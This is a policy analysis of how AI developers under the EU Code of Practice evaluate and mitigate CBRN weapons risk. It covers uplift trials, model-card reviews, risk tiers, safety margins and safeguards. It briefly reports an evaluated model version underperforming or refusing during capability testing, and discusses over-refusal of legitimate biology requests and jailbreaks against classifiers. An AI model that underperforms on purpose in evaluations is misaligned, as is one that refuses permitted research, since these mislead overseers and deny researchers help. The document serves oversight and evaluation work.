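The AI Office proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanied the workshop report on 21 October. Evaluators should know the field of the risk, have the skills to assess it and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. For CBRN, this would favour teams with biologists or chemists over general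 software-testing firms. Participants responded positively to the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, had set stricter conditions a month earlier for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, their organisations should have no other significant business with the companies, and no payment should depend on what they find. This would allow an ordinary fee for testing but not a large consulting contract on the side. It seems a workable reading of "financial dependence" in the Code as well, since a ban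 on all payment would leave testing to charities and governments.

### What different kinds of test can show

Four of the example methods in Measure 3.2 matter most for CBRN: question sets, expert red-teaming, proxy tests for classified matters and human uplift studies. The Code does not rank them, although they measure different things.

Question sets are cheap, quick to repeat and easy to compare between models. The Virology Capabilities Test is a prominent example, and its questions include images. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, the model scored 0.58 on this test, while the experts who provided the human baseline averaged 0.221. This wide gap shows that the model knows a great deal of virology. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write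 such questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a weapons scenario with the model and rate the help they get. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But the panels are usually small, and the ratings depend on which experts take part. An expert may fill gaps in the model's plan without noticing and rate it too highly, or may learn little from it because they already know the subject.

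A proxy test replaces a task that involves material too sensitive to use, such as classified weapons data, with a public or harmless task that needs similar skills. Evaluators can then test a model without giving its developer state secrets. The main difficulty is showing that the two tasks are similar enough, since only people with access to the secret material can check.

Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with other resources. They are the closest match to the Code's wording about "lowering the barriers to entry", but they are slow and expensive, and many stop at written plans. *Section 2*, an online extract from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports one such trial in virology. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent (a system that carries out several steps by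 itself). People with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model therefore made the plans much better, but they still had serious flaws, and the trial doesn't show whether anyone could have carried them out.

### The novice biology trial

Hong and colleagues tested that last step in what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a real laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, funded the study. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

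The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure in advance.

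Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

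The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added only in the last weeks.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone in either group did.

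| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the model group if the models made no difference. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the last row is significant, and it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. DNA assembly went worse, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

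Because so few people finished, the team pooled all five tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the chance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the model group. This suggests that the models helped beginners to start and get further, though usually not to finish.

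The null result on the main measure is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates it found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial shows a gap between test scores and practical help. The models of mid-2025 already beat experts on several biology benchmarks, yet beginners who used them rarely completed the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The heaviest users of the models did no better at cell culture than the others. But 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, so some of the gap may come from how people used the models rather than what the models could do. Four hours of training is also little compared with the months a determined group could spend practising.

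The design also leaves out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made success harder, but they also could not work outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. All of them were novices, so the trial provides evidence about lower barriers but little about greater impact, the other half of the Code's definition. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

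For a model released in late 2026, the trial counts as background information under Measure 3.1 but cannot replace tests of the new model under Measure 3.2. The need for manual skill will not have changed much, and the study remains a good reason to distrust high quiz scores as a measure of danger. However, the 1.42 figure comes from a trial of models that developers have since replaced several times. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with the trial's findings, which concern novices, but it suggests that the upper limit of 2.62 is not a safe guide to current models.

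Repeating the trial for every model would be hard. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after the date of the Mythos 5.1 card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It might be better for several signatories to pay for a trial together once or twice a year and use quicker tests to compare later models with those in the trial. Recital (e) of the chapter encourages this kind of sharing.

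### Claude Mythos 5.1 checked against Appendix 3

The Mythos 5.1 card of September 2026 is a public document, not the Model Report sent to the AI Office, so gaps in the card do not prove a breach of the Code. Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Code's requirements, and the card applies that framework's tiers.

On the automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In a test of whether the model could design DNA that would get past screening by DNA suppliers, it met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. On the prediction part of an RNA sequence design task, it did better than 90% of the 57 skilled people who had attempted the task since 2018.

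The human ratings were lower. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0. Reviewers also found errors of scale and figures that were guesses, and people who knew how to challenge the model caught such mistakes more often.

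Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and treats it as if it can. It also concluded that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to make new ones. MCNAIR, which externally reviewed the determination, notes that because Anthropic already assumes the model can help make known weapons, its assessment concentrates on whether the model can replace those specialists.

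| Rule in Appendix 3 | Public evidence for Mythos 5.1 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (3.2) | Version without safeguards, extended reasoning, web search and research tools | Good, except that this version sometimes refused or underperformed |
| Internal validity (3.1) | Eight runs per model on the RNA task; three chemistry experts | Good for automated biology, weak for chemistry |
| External validity (3.1) | Long, multi-step exercises, but no laboratory trial with a control group | Partial |
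| Reproducibility (3.1) | Unpublished data for the RNA and protein tasks | Depends on what the AI Office receives |
| Qualified staff (3.4) | Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence | Good |
| Time (3.4) | Limits for single exercises, such as 16 hours | No total testing time |
| External evaluators (3.5) | Outside organisations built, ran or graded several tests | Unclear which ones count as independent |

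Elicitation is the hardest entry to judge. For red-teaming, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. It suspects that this version showed some weaknesses, such as poor calibration, more strongly than the final model, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence. Those weaknesses are part of its case that the model cannot replace specialists, so the test may have understated what the final model can do, which Appendix 3.2 is meant to prevent. Anthropic says that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final version. This helps, but the evidence would be stronger if the same experts had compared the two versions.

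The card acknowledges that its test results may not carry over to real-world conditions. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a passing design would work biologically. In another exercise, five biologists paired with specialists in language models planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but the exercise had no control group working without it. In the novice trial, model users' belief that the models had helped them declined from the second week to the eighth, so such opinions can depend on when participants are asked.

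Anthropic says that external evaluators test model versions with and without safety training, and that it considers their views when making release decisions. In the chemical and biological section, the outside organisations include Dyno Therapeutics, which graded the RNA task, and SecureBio, which helped to create the virology tests. Writing or grading a test for a developer differs from an independent evaluation, in which the outsider chooses the methods and reaches its own conclusion, so a regulator would want to know which role each organisation had.

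The November tests of Mythos 5.2 used similar methods. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new card's estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the model stays below the higher tier but asks what score would have put it there. He also doubts that these methods will detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The second criticism matters more for Appendix 3, because open-ended testing is supposed to catch unexpected gains in ability.

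### The missing evidence on radiological and nuclear risk

Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. The Mythos 5.1 card has automated tests for biology only, so its findings on chemical weapons rest on a few experts who disagreed. Its weapons section does not cover radiological or nuclear risk. This focus on biology predates the Code. Anthropic's 2025 evaluations for Claude Opus 4 had "CBRN" in their title, but they mainly described biological threats.

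Tests of a model's nuclear capabilities are rare, partly because fissile material is hard to get and partly because the most important nuclear knowledge is secret, so a company cannot simply write questions about it and hire academics to mark the answers. These reasons apply less to radiological weapons, which need a radioactive source rather than a nuclear explosive. Some of these sources are used in hospitals and industry.

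A signatory must still assess radiological and nuclear risks. A modest assessment could consist of one scenario for each, a review of the open literature, interviews with specialists and a proxy test that a government laboratory has checked. Some signatories may already give the AI Office a similar assessment in confidence, but the public cannot tell whether a developer found these risks to be low or never measured them.

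## How signatories must decide whether CBRN risk is acceptable

After estimating how much CBRN risk its model creates, a signatory must decide whether that risk is acceptable. The Code leaves it to signatories to set the limits. Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes its limits into its Framework, the company-wide document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and then applies them to each model.

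### Risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define tiers for CBRN risk and the other three specified systemic risks. Tiers are levels of capability or risk that trigger stated safeguards. Signatories can use another kind of test only for risks they have identified themselves, such as a threat to privacy, and only if tiers do not suit the risk.

The Code of Practice requires signatories to define risk tiers by what the model can do. They may add other measures, such as how readily the model answers dangerous questions, but may not use those alone. This makes sense for weapons risk because a model that refuses every question about toxins still holds the knowledge, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use that knowledge.

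The tiers must also be measurable. "At least 20% of novices complete these tasks with the model's help" would qualify, but "gives dangerous help with biology" would not, because two testers could disagree about whether a model meets it. The Code does not require numbers, though, and most of the tiers that companies have published contain none.

Signatories must set at least one tier above the level their model has reached, so that there is always a threshold a better version could cross. If the model reaches the top tier, the signatory must define a higher one.

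For each tier, the Framework must describe in broad terms which safeguards the provider would need. It must also explain how the provider will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps both the CBRN risk and the model's overall systemic risk acceptable. The Code does not explain how to add risks together, so if a model were just within the limits for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control at once, its provider would have to decide whether the overall risk was acceptable.

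The tier a model reaches determines which safeguards it needs, and the signatory then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Reaching a tier does not automatically make the risk unacceptable.

### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

When a signatory applies its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The sources of risk can change after the assessment, for example if the signatory connects the model to software for designing proteins. The assessment can be wrong because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or the signatory's earlier assessments proved inaccurate. Safeguards can also fail when users find ways around them.

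The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. Anthropic's experience suggests that a precise size would be hard to set. According to the changelog in its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an early version used a sixfold buffer in testing. Anthropic replaced this with informal estimates in October 2024 because it considered the science of testing too immature for a precise buffer. Google DeepMind builds its margin into the timing of its tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should go off early enough that a model does not reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

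Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or internally using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. It must, as necessary, hold the model back, restrict who can use it or how, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

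A provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawal does little once people have downloaded the weights. A provider that plans to publish the weights therefore needs a wider safety margin from the start.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company, Provider A, has two CBRN tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if at least 20% of novices complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks with its help. The tasks stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Tier 2 starts at 50%. Provider A tests its new model without safeguards on 217 people, and 37 of them (17%) succeed. The 95% confidence interval is 12% to 22%.

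Without a margin, Provider A could declare that the model has not reached Tier 1 and release it with no extra safeguards. But the test cannot rule out a true rate of 20% or more. If the errors are normally distributed and Provider A has no other evidence, the chance of this is about one in eight, which is a high chance of misjudging a model that might help people make weapons.

The interval also accounts only for chance variation in who took part. Participants might have done better with more practice, and users might later share better prompts or gain access to a new tool. Any of these would raise the real figure.

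Provider A should treat Tier 1 as reached because the top of its test's error range crosses that tier. Measure 4.1 does not state this rule, but Provider A could hardly call its margin appropriate if it ignored the error range.

A larger trial could change the answer. With 1,000 participants, the range around the same 17% would have been about 15% to 19%. Provider A could then argue that the model was below Tier 1, provided that it had also dealt with the other uncertainties. With only 77 participants, as in the model group of Hong and colleagues' novice trial, the range would have been about 9% to 25%. The margin therefore gives companies a reason to pay for larger trials.

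Provider A now has to show that the risk is acceptable with the Tier 1 safeguards in place. If it has not built them, Measure 4.2 does not allow it to release the model. Provider A could filter biological questions, give the unfiltered version only to vetted laboratories, and hire people to try to break the filters, then repeat the assessment.

In the second assessment, the model would still be in Tier 1, because filters do not change its underlying capabilities. The outcome would depend on how likely a malicious novice is to get past the filters. If the hired testers got past them in an afternoon, Provider A still could not release the model. The Framework must include a higher tier that the model has not reached, and Tier 2 meets that requirement. If the 20% tier had been the highest, Provider A would have had to add another above it.

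Companies have made similar decisions about real models. Anthropic had already prepared stronger safeguards when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model did not need these safeguards but that the next ones were increasingly likely to. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the ordinary safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities.

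### The companies' thresholds compared

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral have committed to the Safety and Security chapter. The table draws on documents from April to July 2026, except for OpenAI's Tier 3 response, which comes from an April 2025 policy, and xAI's limit, which comes from an August 2025 framework.

| Company and level | Domains covered | Actor assumed | Threshold | Response |
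|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Chemical and biological | Novice with a basic technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | No release until safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Mainly biological | Expert, or no human at all | Expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model completes the work alone with laboratory equipment | Safeguards during development as well |
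| Anthropic, known weapons | Chemical and biological | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Model can "significantly help" them make or obtain weapons, and use them | Filters, access controls, attack testing and security measures |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Chemical and biological | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed | Equally strong protections for more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
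| Google DeepMind, tracked level | All four, in a single level | Low to medium resources | Material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | Safeguards and a review before outside release |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | All four, in a single level | Low to medium resources | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |
| xAI | All four in its 2026 definition; the 2025 limit covers biology and chemistry | Malicious users | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Condition for release |
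| Mistral | No public framework known | – | – | – |

OpenAI's rows come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework it uses for the Code. The Tier 3 response comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that OpenAI (2026) says is still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's rows come from its voluntary policy, not its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic says covers all four CBRN domains with its own tiers. The findings in the Mythos 5.1 card suggest that the Frontier Compliance Framework's chemical and biological tiers are close to those in the table.

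OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds both concern people with some technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) had already described an emerging consensus among developers on a core threshold for biology. The two companies' higher thresholds concern new weapons, which fall under the "greater impact" half of the Code's definition.

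Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for new weapons or for well-funded groups. A model that was useless to amateurs but enabled a large, well-funded team to make something worse than any known agent might not reach either of the company's levels. None of the thresholds in the table covers accidents, although OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk repeats the Code's phrase "attacks or accidents".

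The companies also disagree about how much harm counts. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A chemical attack that killed several hundred people would far exceed OpenAI's threshold but fall well short of Anthropic's new-weapons threshold.

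#### Radiological and nuclear risk

OpenAI has no tier for radiological or nuclear weapons. It says it cannot fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting, and it plans to keep developing threat models and to consult national security experts. This reason does not explain why it has no radiological tier.

Google DeepMind names all four domains and sets one shared threshold for them. It does not publish the "reference scenarios" behind that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involves a radiological attack.

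Measure 4.1 calls for tiers for each systemic risk, and the Code treats CBRN as one risk, so a signatory could argue that biological and chemical tiers are enough. But it would still have to conclude that CBRN risk as a whole is acceptable, and a tier that only measures help with pathogens cannot support that conclusion for radiological weapons.

#### Can anyone measure these tiers?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's April 2025 policy, points out that the wording of OpenAI's threshold for novices leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of them or all of them. OpenAI kept this wording for Tier 2 in 2026. The company sets pass marks for its tests in advance, but it treats a pass as a sign that a model may have reached a tier and then makes a "holistic judgment". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model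 has crossed a threshold.

This caution is reasonable because tests go out of date quickly and a model can pass one without being dangerous. But two competent teams could look at the same results and put a model in different tiers, which fits poorly with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. A company could keep the broad wording and add a number that it revises every year, such as the success rate in Provider A's example.

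xAI's limit has the opposite problem. It is easy to measure but does not describe a capability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company policies with Measure 4.1, records the limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions. This measures how often the model's refusals fail. The figure would be the same for a model that knew almost nothing about pathogens and for one that knew more than any virologist, and only the second would be dangerous. A persistent user can also ask again in other words. On its own, the limit would not meet the Code's requirement for tiers based on capabilities.

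xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, concentrates on malicious use and on attempts to get around safeguards. Its definition of CBRN risk covers help with developing, preparing or carrying out any of the four kinds of attack.

Mistral is the main European developer in the group, and the least is known about its limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, covers twelve companies' policies but not Mistral's. The list predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so Mistral may have published something since. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Mistral a failing grade and ranked it last. A signatory can give the AI Office a Framework without publishing it in full, so Mistral may have tiers even if it has not made them public.

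#### What the companies compare their models with

Since the Code sets no baseline for "lower barriers", the companies have chosen their own, mostly fixed points in the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With baselines like these, a model cannot stay below a threshold merely because a competitor's model from the month before was almost as capable.

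Companies also consider rivals' models when they judge the remaining risk. Google DeepMind takes into account what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if a similar one with weak safeguards is already available. Anthropic also allows this kind of argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

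The reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker who can already use an unprotected model gains little from a second one. It fails if every company relies on it, because each could then cite the others' weak safeguards and none would have to improve its own.

Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for rewriting its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations alone. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds its model's CBRN risk unacceptable must not proceed, even if a competitor does. The Code is therefore stricter than Anthropic's policy on this point.

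### Forecasts of the next tier

Under Measure 1.1, a Framework must also include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Provider A, with a model in Tier 1, would have to predict when it will have one in Tier 2. It could give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 30% chance within six months and a 70% chance within a year. It must explain its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

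Forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. A company that expects to reach Tier 2 in eight months but needs a year to develop the necessary safeguards still has time to change its plans. Under Measure 4.2, a company must also act when it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, and its own forecast would be strong evidence of what it could foresee. This gives companies a reason to predict late dates. The safety margin partly corrects for this because it must take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that keeps reaching tiers earlier than it predicted should set a larger margin next time.

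METR (2025) published a sample Framework for companies to adapt, which includes a section on "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". OpenAI's public summary has no such forecasts. The full version that the AI Office receives may contain them, but outsiders could not check their accuracy.

The Code allows signatories to use surveys and forecasts produced with other providers. The signatory taskforce, where the AI Office meets signatories, has discussed pooling forecasts. A pooled forecast would balance one company's optimism with another's caution, and could show the AI Office when several companies expect to cross a risk threshold at about the same time.

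To combine their forecasts, the companies would first need to forecast the same event. OpenAI's Tier 3 and Google DeepMind's critical level describe different abilities, so an average of the dates forecast for each would mean little. The companies could agree on a shared question, such as when any company's model will first enable a fifth of novices to complete a fixed set of tasks. They would also need to keep their release plans confidential, perhaps by sending their estimates to the AI Office and receiving only the combined result. Each signatory would still need a forecast for its own models, because an industry average does not show when a particular company will reach its next tier.

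### Who has the last word on acceptable risk

Measure 4.1 can be criticised for letting companies set their own limits, because a developer under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that fixing the tiers in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. CSET also found that almost no company had defined acceptable risk when the Code came out, so even self-set tiers were an improvement.

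Fixed tiers offer less protection than this suggests, because a signatory can update its Framework. After seeing the 17% result, Provider A could raise Tier 1 from 20% to 25%. The Code does not forbid this, but it requires a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed, and the signatory must give the AI Office the full text within five business days after confirming the update. Because the Code does not clearly require a gap between an update and a release, the AI Office could receive the new tier after the model's public release.

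Provider A would also have to defend the new number. It must justify its tiers in the Framework. In the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office before release, it must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, how large the margins are and what would make the reasoning fail. A larger study showing that success on these tasks rarely carries over to dangerous ones might be an adequate justification, but the fact that the model was about to reach the old tier would not be.

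The AI Office does not have to accept a signatory's conclusion that a risk is acceptable. One of the Code's stated objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess whether signatories comply with the Act, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could decide that a 20% success rate is far too high for a contagious pathogen, and that a company relying on that figure had failed to mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires.

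This works best against obvious failures, such as a tier that nobody can measure, a limit that ignores capabilities or a margin of zero. It is weaker when a company has done careful work but tolerates more risk than the AI Office would like. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a number that would make 20% acceptable and 25% unacceptable. The company will also usually know more about its model than the officials reviewing it.

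Unlike any single company, the AI Office can see every signatory's full Framework. If four companies require strong safeguards when a model can help novices and a fifth waits until it can help experts invent new agents, the fifth will have to explain why. The AI Office could also turn the common practice into guidance. But as CSET points out, signatories only have to publish summaries, and only under limited conditions, so independent scientists often cannot check whether a company's limit makes sense.

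## Safeguards against misuse and theft of a model

If a model's CBRN risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which limit the harm people can do with a model. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which are meant to stop anyone from stealing it.

### What Measure 5.1 requires

Measure 5.1 does not make any particular safeguard compulsory. Samwald and colleagues list eight examples, and a signatory can use some or all of them, or something else. Whatever it chooses must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Measure's two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions, and fine-tuning attacks, which use further training to remove those restrictions.

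Signatories must also take into account how they release the model, since this can affect whether a safeguard is adequate. For example, a filter that runs on the company's servers can protect a chatbot but not a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a finding of acceptable risk depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests of that safeguard must be. Testers must consider how far it works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Provider A, the hypothetical company whose model helped 17% of novices, could release its model only because of its filters, so it would have to test them much more thoroughly than a company whose model contained little knowledge of biology. The appendix does not specify how long a safeguard must withstand attack or how many dangerous requests may get through.

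### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Before training a model, a developer can remove dangerous texts from the training data, such as those about making viruses more contagious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this kind of safeguard "capability limitation" and describes it as common for language models. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reports in *2025 in Review* that developers used its lists of dangerous biological topics when designing several leading models.

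If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning something, neither a jailbreak nor a thief who copies the model can extract it. Filtering may also keep the model in a lower risk tier, unlike training it to refuse, because the Code defines tiers by capabilities.

Filtering hazardous texts out of a model's training data can seriously hinder research because vaccine developers need many of the same texts. A company also cannot easily restore the missing knowledge for a trusted laboratory without training another version of the model. The safeguard is weaker if the model can search the web or run specialist software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general AI systems with biological tools may create capabilities that evaluators miss when they test each one alone.

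Testers can measure the filter's effect by running the same CBRN tests on models trained with and without it, giving the models any tools that users will have. They can then try to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Ordinary biology tests would show how much useful knowledge the model has lost. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also describes "unlearning", which tries to remove hazardous knowledge after training, and weight-locking, which makes that knowledge harder to recover through fine-tuning.

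More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data before it reaches developers and is used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. It works best against people who ask openly and give up easily. Because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, anyone who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals.

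It is hard for developers to decide which biology requests a model should refuse. As SecureBio explains in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, people can use methods for making vaccines to produce dangerous viruses. If the model refuses too many requests, students and medical researchers won't get the help they need.

Evaluators therefore need to measure both how many dangerous requests the model refuses and how many harmless ones it refuses by mistake. Refusal benchmarks such as *BioTIER* (2026) provide standard sets of questions for this. xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions concerns refusals of dangerous requests, so it is relevant evidence under Appendix 3.3 even though it makes a poor risk tier.

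### Filtering requests and answers

Many developers also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes their use in Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, but one that is less helpful to someone with malicious aims.

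Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. It chose a very broad filter to avoid delaying the model's release by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it diverted about 85% fewer biology questions after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. Patients and doctors benefited most, for example with questions about symptoms or test results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

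The 85% figure measures how much less the filter interferes with ordinary users, not how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but Appendix 3.3 also calls for tests against people trying to fool it.

Outsiders can help with those tests. In its 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it paid people who found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. It also hired firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks and stolen login details. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that some companies' defences were strong, while testers broke others quickly and cheaply.

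### Trusted access for biologists

A classifier often cannot tell a scientist from an attacker, because both may ask the same question. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Checking who the user is can provide information missing from the question.

Trusted access lets a company keep strict filters for the public and relax them for vetted biologists. Recital (f) supports this approach by calling for safeguards that do not hinder useful biomedical work. Measure 5.1 also lists limiting access to vetted users among its examples.

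However, the recital does not create a duty. A biologist cannot use it to demand access if a model refuses to answer legitimate questions, and neither Measure 5.1 nor Appendix 3.3 expressly requires signatories to count such refusals.

OpenAI runs two programmes of this kind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model for organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. The other programme covers OpenAI's general models. Under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must prove its identity and explain how the research fits its mission. It must also name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard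 safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strict safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists apply through a verification programme, and the company by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. The Code's glossary generally treats all versions that contribute to a systemic risk as one model, including advanced versions with few safeguards. A signatory therefore cannot assess only the version it sells to the public.

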